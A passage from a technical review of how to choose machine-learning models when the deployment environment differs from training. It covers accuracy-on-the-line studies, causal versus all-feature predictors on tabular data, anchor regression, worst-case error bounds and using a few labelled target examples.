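That reasoning assumes the trend will continue, which accuracies from two years can't establish. The target might resemble the first year, or differ in a way that harms B but not A. More data from the same two environments couldn't determine w, because w describes how the target differs from them.

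More data would still make the estimates of the gaps more precise. With 1,000 validation examples from each environment, the standard error of B's gap is 1.8 points, which is larger than the gap. If the true gap were 3 points and the mean stayed the same, w would have to exceed 1.5 for B to be selected.

Requiring a minimum mean accuracy has the same effect as setting w. If we choose the model with the smallest gap among those that meet the minimum, we get C for any minimum up to 50%, B between 50% and 79.5%, and A between 79.5% and 90%. With several environments, a developer could treat each in turn as the target and use whichever weight works best. The developer then doesn't have to guess w, but must assume, as leave-one-out does, that the target will differ from the training environments in much the same way as they differ from one another.

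### Matching the rule to the data

The choice of rule should therefore depend on what data the developer has and which assumptions about the target they can defend. Even a few labelled examples from the target are usually worth using in the decision.

| Available | Defensible rule | Assumption to defend |
|---|---|---|
| One training environment | Highest held-out accuracy | The target resembles it |
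| Labelled groups whose proportions may change | Highest accuracy in the worst group | Each group stays the same |
| Three or more varied environments | Highest average accuracy when each is left out | The target comes from the same population of environments |
| Several environments and a reason to expect a correlation to reverse | Lowest calibration error above a minimum accuracy fixed in advance | What is stable in training stays stable, and the minimum is low enough for an invariant model |
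| Unlabelled target inputs | Highest held-out accuracy, with effective invariance as a check | The alteration leaves the right answer unchanged but disturbs the spurious feature |
| A trusted causal graph | Highest held-out accuracy among models consistent with it | The graph also holds in the target |
| Labelled target data | Highest accuracy on one part, with the rest kept for a final test | The sample represents future use |

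## Does the model that fits best also transfer best?

Choosing models by held-out accuracy often works well even when the target differs from the training environments, although the method's guarantee doesn't cover such targets. The best evidence comes from a comparison of thousands of image models and a test of causal features on tables of personal data. Later studies found real datasets where the models that do best in training do worst in the target, and questioned whether the usual benchmarks could reveal such cases.

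### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on held-out images from its training environment and on images from a shifted environment. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks and differed in hyperparameters, training time and amount of training data.

Miller and colleagues plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, with both axes rescaled by the probit function, and the points usually lay close to a straight line. The probit function turns an accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). In the table, R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for.

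| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | New test set collected in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | New test set collected in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
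| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The models lost accuracy in the shifted environment, but their ranking by accuracy stayed largely the same. Training longer, using more data or changing the hyperparameters moved a model along the line relating accuracy in the original environment to accuracy in the shifted one. This fits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that carefully tuned ERM does about as well as methods designed for new environments.

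However, these figures cover models of very different quality, and a developer usually has to choose among similar ones. Suppose the candidates' training accuracies span a tenth of the original range, while the scatter around the line stays the same. An R² of 0.997 then falls to 0.77, and the 0.984 for satellite images falls to 0.38. The line may therefore be little help in choosing between two good models, even if it reliably separates good models from poor ones.

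### Why the points form a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. There are two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = +1. An example has d features with mean yμ and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. In the target environment the mean becomes y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. For a linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1, working out the two accuracies gives

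probit(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(training accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · θ·Δ.

With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero and all the classifiers lie near a single line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 90% accuracy in training gets 81.5% in the target, and one with 95% gets 87.5%.

The result requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the models. A spurious feature violates this condition because training gives weight to the same feature that the shift affects.

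The model also predicts a weaker trend if the shift changes how the features vary together. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The trend's R² was 0.44 with independent noise on every pixel and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

The clearest exception among the real datasets was Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from five hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital. The wildlife photographs were a milder exception, because networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. Held-out accuracy could therefore mislead a developer comparing models across the two groups.

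### Causal features on tables of personal data

If the causal argument applies to ordinary datasets, models built on causes should lose less accuracy in a new environment. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted each task's features by their causal relationship to the outcome, based on existing research and expert advice.

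One task is to predict whether a person has a diagnosis of diabetes, and the environments are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt sorted its 25 features as follows:

| Group | Features | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking | 4 |
| Arguably causal | The causal features, plus others such as obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking and mental health | 17 |
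| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance | 6 |

A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it fails the second condition because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome. For example, diabetes makes high blood pressure more likely, and the cost of treatment encourages people to take out insurance. Two of the 25 features fit none of the groups.

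For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, tuned each kind over 50 trials, and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy in the training environments. They trained about 42,000 models in total. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training and target environments, up to statistical error.

Models using all features also lost significantly less accuracy under the shift than the causal models in seven tasks. The causal models had a smaller drop in only one task, hospital mortality, and only because they predicted the same outcome for almost every patient. In 15 tasks, the drop for models using the arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop for models using all features.

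The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved target accuracy in all five tasks that had any. Models using only the anti-causal features did no better than a constant answer in training, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the target.

### How far the result reaches

The theory requires all the direct causes, but the conservative causal sets leave out many plausible ones. In seven tasks, the models trained on these sets did little more than predict the most common answer. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test, although they may include some effects of the outcome and still miss unrecorded causes.

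Nastl and Hardt checked whether misclassified features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none of these feature sets beat the full set. The exception was in predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where dropping the skill the question tests improved target accuracy. The skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, and Nastl and Hardt could not explain why leaving it out helped.

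Some of the tasks also leave little room for any set of features to outperform the others. In the diabetes task, the best models from every set and a model that always predicts "no diabetes" had target accuracies within about one percentage point of each other. The constant model's accuracy fell by between four and five points in the target because diabetes is more common there, and choosing different features cannot remove that part of the drop.

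Every feature set was tuned the same way, on validation data from the training environments, so the tuning doesn't explain why the causal sets did worse. But it limits what we can learn from the study about selection. If the search produced a less accurate but more stable model that used all the features, the procedure discarded it. The same applies to IRM and the other causal training methods, which never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks with enough environments to run them. On Colored MNIST, this way of tuning had removed IRM's whole advantage.

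Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory, but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. One assumption is that the shifts are large. In their simulations, as in the two-hospital example, causal features did best only under a strong shift. Another assumption is that the causal mechanism stays the same, but they cite research in which smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

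They also suggest why using all the features might work. If each environment is a positive reweighting of the others, the best possible classifier in one is the best in all, and standard methods often come close to it on tabular data with few features. The claim that the best classifier is shared holds if the weights depend only on the features. It fails on Colored MNIST, where every combination of digit, colour and label occurs in both training and target, but the best use of colour is reversed.

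For tables of personal data, the study is strong evidence against limiting a model to features that experts believe are causes. Nastl and Hardt argue that the burden is on proponents of causal methods to find real benchmarks where the methods succeed. They name two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system.

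### When better fit means worse transfer

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of ten networks that differed only in their random seed, using ten new seeds for each network and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the retrained versions that were slightly more accurate in the training hospitals were less accurate in the new hospital.

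The first classifiers differed little in training accuracy, so more were trained with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Training accuracy varied much more among these. Accuracy in the new hospital rose with training accuracy up to a point, then fell.

They also showed how earlier studies could have missed this trade-off. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends merged into a vertical line. Discarding models with lower held-out accuracy hides the trade-off in the same way, because those are the models that would reveal it.

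Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships between held-out and target accuracy, of varying strength, in four of five further datasets. The trade-off was clear in two of them, Waterbirds (bird pictures with misleading backgrounds) and a set of research papers from different years. In both, the model version with the highest held-out accuracy was often not the best in the target.

The two-hospital example shows how one spurious feature can produce all of these patterns. Take predictors that put weight b on the symptom reading and 1 − b on the toxin exposure. Their mean squared errors are:

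| Weight b | Training (t = 0.3 on average) | New hospital, t = 0.5 | New hospital, t = 1 | New hospital, t = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 5.38 |

At t = 0.5, the four models rank in the same order as in training. At t = 1, transfer improves with fit until the last step, where the best-fitting model does worse than the second-best-fitting one. At t = 9, the order is reversed. Teney and colleagues also arrange the patterns by the size of the shift, with a rising line for mild shifts and a falling one for larger shifts, although they call this ordering informal.

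Their evidence shows that the inverse pattern occurs in real data, but they say it is difficult to estimate how often. Even when one set of models shows a trade-off, other methods may improve accuracy in both settings. The best published methods for Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge about the task, exceed the highest accuracies in this experiment in both the training and target hospitals.

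### Memorized label errors

When many training labels are wrong, models that are more accurate on the training distribution can be less accurate on the target distribution. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained small networks on a version of Colored MNIST until they made no training errors, which meant memorizing every wrong label. Accuracy on the two distributions rose together when few labels were wrong, but target accuracy fell as accuracy on the training distribution rose when many were.

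They repeated this with over 400 models on satellite images, after adding an artificial link between regions and labels and corrupting labels with probability 0.5. The relationship was negative among the models that memorized the wrong labels. It was positive with clean labels, despite the artificial link, and positive but weaker when early stopping, stronger regularization or a smaller network prevented full memorization.

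To memorize a wrong label, a model has to use details of the example that have nothing to do with its true class. Each detail may get only a small weight, but a shift that moves many of them can outweigh the useful features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a bound for linear classifiers. Suppose k irrelevant features each have a weight of size τ, and the shift moves each one by γ on average in the direction that lowers the score, with standard deviation σ. If an example's score was positive but no more than C before the shift, and C is less than kτγ, the chance of misclassifying it afterwards is at least

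1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²τ²)).

With τ = 0.1, γ = 0.2, σ = 1 and C = 1, this is 39% for 100 irrelevant features and 99.8% for 400.

More training data can make a model transfer worse when labels are noisy, because the same rate of labelling errors gives the model more errors to memorize. In linear simulations with noisy labels, a larger training set raised training accuracy and lowered target accuracy. Without memorized errors, more data can improve transfer. In a Colored MNIST experiment in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ERM's target accuracy was 13 points below a greyscale model's with 500 training images, but only 3 points below with 2,000.

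A developer can act on this without knowing the target, by checking the labels and stopping training before the model fits all of them. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) also concludes that label noise increases ERM's reliance on spurious correlations.

### Do the benchmarks contain the harmful shift?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark can't test robustness to spurious features unless relying on them hurts performance in its target. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the non-causal correlations must either reverse in the target or become much weaker relative to the noise. When this holds, training and target accuracy no longer have a strong positive correlation.

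In the hospital table, the models that rely most on the symptom reading would score best on a benchmark whose target has t = 0.5. A researcher might conclude from this that spurious features are harmless, but the same models would fail at t = 9.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize a collapsed lung partly by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The tube still helps the model on images from another hospital if those patients were also imaged after treatment. Relying on the tube hurts only with untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

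Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts that includes Camelyon17. Most of the datasets showed accuracy on the line and therefore failed the condition, so ERM's good results on them are weaker evidence for fit-based selection.

When testing whether a method resists spurious features, it makes sense to set aside benchmarks where those features do no harm. But doing so when deciding how to choose a model for ordinary use would exclude the cases where fit-based selection works. A dataset of real hospitals or years is some evidence of how often harmful shifts occur, even if it is a poor test of robustness. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which would provide shifts that are both harmful and realistic.

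Using only benchmarks with harmful shifts would not settle which method is best either. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods' scores on their worst group across several such benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, another image dataset.

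### Failures hidden in the average

A target set can show a rising line overall and still contain many examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each one classified correctly. For a chosen subset size S, the method looks for the examples that minimize

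correlation(training accuracy, accuracy on the subset) + λ(S − size of the subset)².

To make the search practical, each example gets a weight between 0 and 1, which gradient steps push towards one end or the other. Repeating this for different values of S shows how large a subset can be while its correlation stays at −0.3 or below:

| Dataset | Full target set | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
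| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between fit and transfer was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. PACS contained few images like those in these subsets, and a subset with 60% of its images had a correlation of about zero.

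The average can rise while most examples get worse. If a better model loses one point of accuracy on 77% of the X-rays, it only has to gain about 3.4 points on the rest to raise the average. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the losses, so a value of −0.60 could describe a steep decline or a slight but consistent one.

### Could the search produce such subsets by chance?

A search over this many subsets will nearly always find one with a negative correlation among the models it uses. Suppose every model guessed at random on a group of difficult images. About half the images would happen to favour the weaker models, and a subset made up of those images would show a strong negative correlation. The correlation would disappear with new models, because their guesses would be independent of the earlier ones.

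Salaudeen and colleagues used separate groups of models to find the subsets, tune the search and measure the final correlations, so chance agreement with the first group can't explain a negative correlation in the last. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. The correlation was near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples, so the method was not simply selecting difficult images.

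The separate groups still contained related networks, which may make the same mistakes. When Salaudeen and colleagues put whole families of architectures in different groups, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusions held. The example they published of this check uses the chest X-rays, where the effect was strongest.

Wrong labels in the target set are a more serious alternative explanation, because their effect would carry over to new models. In a task with two classes, a model that correctly identifies a mislabelled image is marked wrong, so better models score worse on such images. This could explain a reversed trend in a small subset like the one in PACS, but it can hardly explain the one in the X-rays. If accuracy on the correctly labelled images rises as usual, label errors reverse the trend only if they affect more than half of the subset, here over 27,500 images. The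 subset also had almost the same share of healthy patients as the full set, so a changed class mix doesn't explain the reversal either.

Results from vision-language models also suggest that the pattern comes from training on these particular environments. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that they had not trained on any of the datasets. In five datasets, the models' accuracy on the selected examples correlated positively with their accuracy on the training environments, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If the selected examples were mostly mislabelled, the better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. However, these models may have seen the public datasets during their own training, which could confound the comparison.

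The search did not hold out any images, which limits how the result can be used. Knowing that a difficult subset exists doesn't tell a hospital which new patients belong to it. In the X-ray data, one condition of the lining of the lungs was more common in the subset, at 68% against 61%, but that difference is a weak guide to which patients belong. Automatically generated descriptions of the subsets in other datasets were unreliable. OODSelect provides good evidence that averages hide systematic failures, but it does not yet give a rule for choosing a model.

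### What a developer can infer from each pattern

A developer needs labelled data from at least one shifted environment to see which pattern applies. If the target has no labelled data, a hospital or year left out of training can stand in for it. Methods that predict target accuracy without labels are not yet a good substitute. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), which covers 10 such methods and 29 shifted datasets, they worked on artificially corrupted images but not on varied natural shifts.

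The plot should include models from different stages of training and models with lower held-out accuracy, because plotting only the most accurate models can hide a trade-off. It should also show each pretrained network and each known subgroup of the data separately.

If the points form a rising line, and the trend holds among the few models under serious consideration, the most accurate of those models is the sensible choice. Favouring stability instead would probably reduce accuracy in both environments. The line supports choosing the most accurate model only for shifts like the one in the plot, so a developer who expects an instrument to fail or a treatment marker to disappear has reason to test that case separately.

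A vertical line of points means the models perform equally well on held-out data, so the developer can choose among them by a stress test or a measure of stability. If all the models perform poorly in the shifted environment, no selection rule will help, and the developer needs different data or a different kind of model.

A falling line means that the models with the highest held-out accuracy get part of that accuracy from something that lowers accuracy in the shifted environment. Stopping training earlier, correcting labels or removing a suspect feature may improve accuracy there. If the target will resemble the shifted environment, the developer should accept lower held-out accuracy in exchange. If the target might resemble either the original or the shifted environment, the choice depends on how likely each is and how harmful the errors would be.

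## How much accuracy should be given up for stability?

A model that uses only the direct causes of the outcome is safe against arbitrarily large changes in the other features, while pooled regression is best when nothing changes. Most shifts lie between these extremes, and a developer who knows something about the shift can often do better than either model. That knowledge may be a limit on the size of the shift, a causal graph, or some data from the target environment.

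### Setting a limit on the shift

In the two-hospital example, a predictor that puts weight b on the symptom reading and 1 − b on the toxin exposure has an error of (1 − b)² + b²t, where t is the variance of the instrument's noise. If t can be at most T, the weight that minimizes the worst-case error is b = 1/(1 + T), which gives an error of T/(1 + T). This is always below the causal model's error of 1 (b = 0), so the causal model is the best choice only if t has no limit.

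| Limit T | Weight on symptom | Worst-case error up to T | Average error in training | Causal model is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (pooled regression) | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.23 | t = 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.24 | t = 2 |
| 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.42 | t = 4.2 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | t = 19 |
| None (causal model) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The size of the expected shift therefore determines how much accuracy to give up. A little protection reduces accuracy very little here, since planning for T = 0.5 instead of 0.3 raises the training error by about 0.01. The limit T doesn't have to be exact, because the compromise beats the causal model until t reaches 2T + 1. A developer who plans for T = 1.6 and meets t = 4 still gets a lower error than the causal model would give. At t = 9, the same compromise has an error of 1.71, which is worse than the causal model's 1 but much better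 than the pooled model's 5.38.

This compromise is easy to compute. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Anchor regression* that protecting against extra measurement noise amounts to ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training error. In the hospital example, the penalty is (T − 0.3)b² because the average noise in training is 0.3.

When the environments hardly differ, there is little shift to protect against. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves that predicting from an invariant set of features is optimal when an adversary chooses the target distribution. On a standard schools dataset, however, its method only matched pooling the data, probably because the environments were too similar.

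### Anchor regression

The limit T has to come from outside the data. Anchor regression uses the training data to find the directions in which shifts occur, and leaves only their size to the developer. It needs an anchor, a variable such as the hospital or the experimental batch that nothing else in the system influences. The method splits each prediction error into a part that is a linear function of the anchor and a remainder. If the anchor records the hospital, the first part is simply the average error in that hospital. The weights on the features then minimize

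E[(remainder)²] + γ · E[(part explained by the anchor)²].

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the usual squared error, which gives ordinary regression. With γ = 0, the method ignores differences in average error between environments. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. That estimate is correct if the anchor affects Y only through the features and is unrelated to any hidden common cause.

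Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an anchor A that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a hidden common cause H:

X = A + H + noise,  Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but ordinary regression gives X a weight of 1.67, because H raises both variables. Working through the objective gives a weight of (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). If a fixed shift s replaces A in the target, the errors are:

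| γ | Weight on X | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.8 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| No limit (causal effect) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The main theorem explains the pattern by showing that, in linear models, the objective equals the largest expected error over all shifts that are in the same directions as those the anchor caused during training and up to √γ times as large. A developer who expects shifts up to twice as large as those in training should therefore set γ to 4. In the table, γ = 5 gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to about 2.24, and the causal weight does better than γ = 5 only beyond 3.46.

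The theorem also holds when the anchor acts directly on Y or H, although instrumental-variables regression no longer recovers the causal effect in those cases. The causal effect can then predict poorly. Suppose A acted on H instead of X in the equations above. The causal weight would have an error of 5 + 4s², while anchor regression with γ = 5 would give X a weight of 2.71 and have an error of about 4.02 + 0.08s². The larger weight helps because X carries information about H.

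But anchor regression protects only against changes like those in the training data, and only against changes in averages. In the two-hospital example, every variable has a mean of zero in both hospitals, so the hospital explains none of the error. The penalty is therefore zero for every model, and the method returns the pooled model whatever γ is.

### Choosing among stable feature sets

A causal graph can show which features have stable mechanisms and which have mutable ones. One safe way for a predictor to use a mutable feature is to treat its value as if an intervention had set it. The value alone then gives no information about the outcome, but it can help to interpret other features. Each subset of the stable features gives one such predictor, and it seems obvious that the best one uses all of them.

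Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, prove that this is right if no stable feature is both a direct effect of the outcome and downstream of one of the outcome's mutable direct effects. They also prove that it can be wrong otherwise.

A medical case with the same graph as their counterexample shows why. In every hospital, three quarters of patients have a disease, and each patient takes one of two tests. Test 1 is positive for two thirds of ill patients and never for healthy ones. The result of test 2 is unrelated to the disease. All of this is the same across hospitals, but who takes which test varies, and the choice can depend on the illness. If we treat the choice of test as random, the probability of disease is 1 after a positive test 1, 0.5 after a negative test 1, and 0.75 after either result of test 2.

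Now suppose a hospital happens to give test 1 to all the ill patients and test 2 to all the healthy ones. Predicting from the test results gives a mean squared error of 0.203, but always predicting 0.75 gives 0.188. Using the results is worse because a third of the ill patients test negative on test 1, which lowers their predictions, and no healthy patient takes test 1, which could have lowered theirs.

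When their condition fails, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case risk of each subset and choose the subset with the lowest. For each subset, they train a network that sets the mutable features from their direct causes to maximize the predictor's error. They prove that the largest error attainable this way is the worst-case risk. Subsets that are equivalent according to the graph have the same risk, so they need to evaluate only one from each group.

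The method was tested on predicting how severely Alzheimer's disease affects patients' daily functioning, using biomarkers and brain region volumes. The estimated worst-case risk ranked the subsets in line with their largest error across patient groups, but validation loss did not. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that every mutable mechanism differs between at least two training environments.

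### Bounding the error in the target

Even with a correct graph and unlimited training data, a model's error in the target may remain undetermined. For example, the graph might show that an instrument's mechanism can change, but not what the new mechanism is. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) calculate the largest error still possible. They search the causal models that reproduce the training data and share every mechanism the graph marks as unchanged for the one in which the classifier does worst in the target. If the variables are discrete and the graph is correct, the bound is tight, meaning that some target consistent with the assumptions reaches it. For larger problems, they use neural networks to represent the unknown mechanisms.

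One example has ten binary causes of Y, a feature W that tracks the noise in Y through a mechanism that can change, and an effect Z of Y whose mechanism is stable.

| Classifier uses | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | One possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The bound for the first classifier is about 90%, so low errors in two environments are weak evidence that it is safe. The classifier that uses Z has the lowest worst-case error, about 5%, although it uses no causes and doesn't fit the training data best.

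Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the bound to train classifiers. They find the worst target for the current classifier, generate data from it, retrain to minimize the largest error over all the data generated so far, and repeat until the bound converges. On Colored MNIST, the worst-case error was about 25% with this method, the same as for a classifier trained on greyscale images, compared with about 95% for ERM and 65% for IRM. They note that the comparison isn't direct, because only their method receives a graph showing that the link between colour and label can change.

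### What unlabelled target data can reveal

A hospital often has records of its new patients well before it knows their outcomes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use such records to decide whether an unstable feature is still worth using. They start from a likely reason why causal features did so poorly in studies such as Nastl and Hardt's, which is that some of the causes are unrecorded. A feature that doesn't cause the outcome can then stand in for a missing cause. Their example is

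Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise,  X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where C₁ is unrecorded and every term on the right has variance 1. Predicting Y from C₂ alone gives an error of 2, and adding X lowers it to 1.5. If the noise in X later rises above a variance of 3, the model that includes X becomes the worse of the two. No outcomes are needed to notice this, because the variance of X minus the variance of C₂ is always 1 plus the noise in X. The developer should drop X when that difference exceeds 4.

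Their algorithm learns such rules from many training environments:

1. Train one model on the pooled data for each candidate subset of the features.
2. Summarize the inputs in each training environment, for instance by their means, standard deviations and correlations, and record which model has the lowest error there.
3. Train a classifier to predict the best subset from the summary.
4. In the target, compute the same summary from unlabelled inputs and use the model that the classifier selects.

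In simulations of the example, the algorithm chose the better subset 97% of the time with 100 training environments for each kind of change, and about 90% of the time with five. When the largest changes in training were less than a third of those in the test, it chose the better subset only 79% of the time.

Zuo and Wang also ran two tests on real data. The first predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from four weather features and treated each of 731 days as an environment. The algorithm had a lower average error than anchor regression, ICP and every fixed subset of the features. ICP did worst because it rejected every subset and had to predict a constant. The second test predicted income in the 50 American states and Puerto Rico. A version of the algorithm that gives features continuous weights again had the lowest average error, but by a modest margin. Two datasets are limited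 evidence, although neither was built to favour or penalise unstable features.

The unlabelled data can also be ambiguous, as in the hospital example. The variance of the symptom reading minus the variance of the exposure equals the noise in the illness plus the noise in the instrument. This difference averages 1.3 in training. Suppose it is 10 in a new hospital. If the instrument noise has risen to 9, the pooled model has an error of 5.38 and the causal model an error of 1. If the instrument noise is unchanged and the noise in the illness has risen to 9.7, the pooled model has an error of 0.69 and the causal model an error of 9.7. With normally distributed variables, the inputs have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so the developer cannot determine from them which model to use.

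### A few labelled examples from the target

With errors as far apart as 5.38 and 1, a handful of patients with known outcomes would usually be enough to make the choice. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out how many are needed. They consider linear regression with plentiful training data and a list of feature sets that might be invariant. They fit a candidate model for each set on the training environments, then use n labelled examples from the target to choose between the models.

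The answer depends on the gap, the difference in target error between the best candidate and the others. Up to constant factors, Kostin and colleagues prove that their procedure matches the best candidate when the gap exceeds

log(number of candidates) / n.

The usual approach chooses the candidate with the lowest average error on the n examples. Its general guarantee requires a gap of order 1/√n, ignoring the number of candidates. For a gap of 0.05, this means about 1/0.05² = 400 examples, compared with 1/0.05 = 20 for the new procedure. These figures come from theoretical guarantees, so the usual approach may need fewer than 400 examples in an easy case. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 512 candidates need only about three times as many examples as eight do.

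The procedure uses the two halves of the target sample for different purposes:

1. Fit a regression to the first half alone. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from this regression's by more than its own sampling error could explain. If none remains, use the regression.
2. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with low error. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from the average, and repeat until no more drop out.

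The first step keeps the result from being much worse than it would be if we ignored the training environments. The second step averages the candidates, so we don't have to choose between them when they are hard to tell apart. In a new hospital with t = 1.6, for example, the pooled model and the causal model both have an error of 1. Their errors partly cancel, so the average of their predictions has an error of 0.62. This average is the predictor with weight 0.38 on the symptom, which is the best compromise for T = 1.6.

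No method can do much better than this. Kostin and colleagues consider two candidates and fewer than about 1/gap examples. They prove that, even with unlimited training data, every method has a fixed chance in some cases of an error that exceeds the best candidate's by at least an eighth of the gap. They leave open whether the logarithm is necessary with more candidates. Having fewer examples than the threshold does limited harm, because a gap too small to detect also adds little error if the choice is wrong.

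The figure of 20 examples applies only when the best candidate is close to the best linear predictor for the target and the variables are bounded. However large the gap is, the theorem also requires a minimum number of target examples that grows slightly faster than the number of features.

Large shifts make the choice easier. In an example based on skin cancer, the outcome has two causes and two effects, and a shift of size s moves both causes and one of the effects. The model built on the causes has an error of 1, and adding the stable effect lowers it to 0.5. The model with all four features has an error of 1/3 + s²/9, so it has the lowest error of the three until s reaches about 1.22. As the shift grows beyond that, fewer examples are needed to reject it. In simulations with medium shifts, four labelled examples were too few to remove the unstable candidates, but eight brought the error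 much closer to that of the best invariant model.

In the same example, if only the first cause varies between the training environments, ICP returns that cause alone. This variable does cause Y, but a model that uses only this variable has an error of 2 + s² because the second cause shifts in the target. The full list of subsets that ICP keeps includes the best invariant set, and a few labelled examples can be enough to identify it.

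### Tests with labelled target data

Kostin and colleagues ran three experiments on real data. Two used the light tunnel, the laboratory device that Kühne and colleagues also studied. In the first, they predicted one light sensor's readings from other measurements. The candidates were the feature sets that ICP kept after comparing three training environments, and the target data came from an intervention that caused a strong shift. The pooled model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and the model built on ICP's output. The new procedure had a low error with few labels and did better than simple selection as the sample grew.

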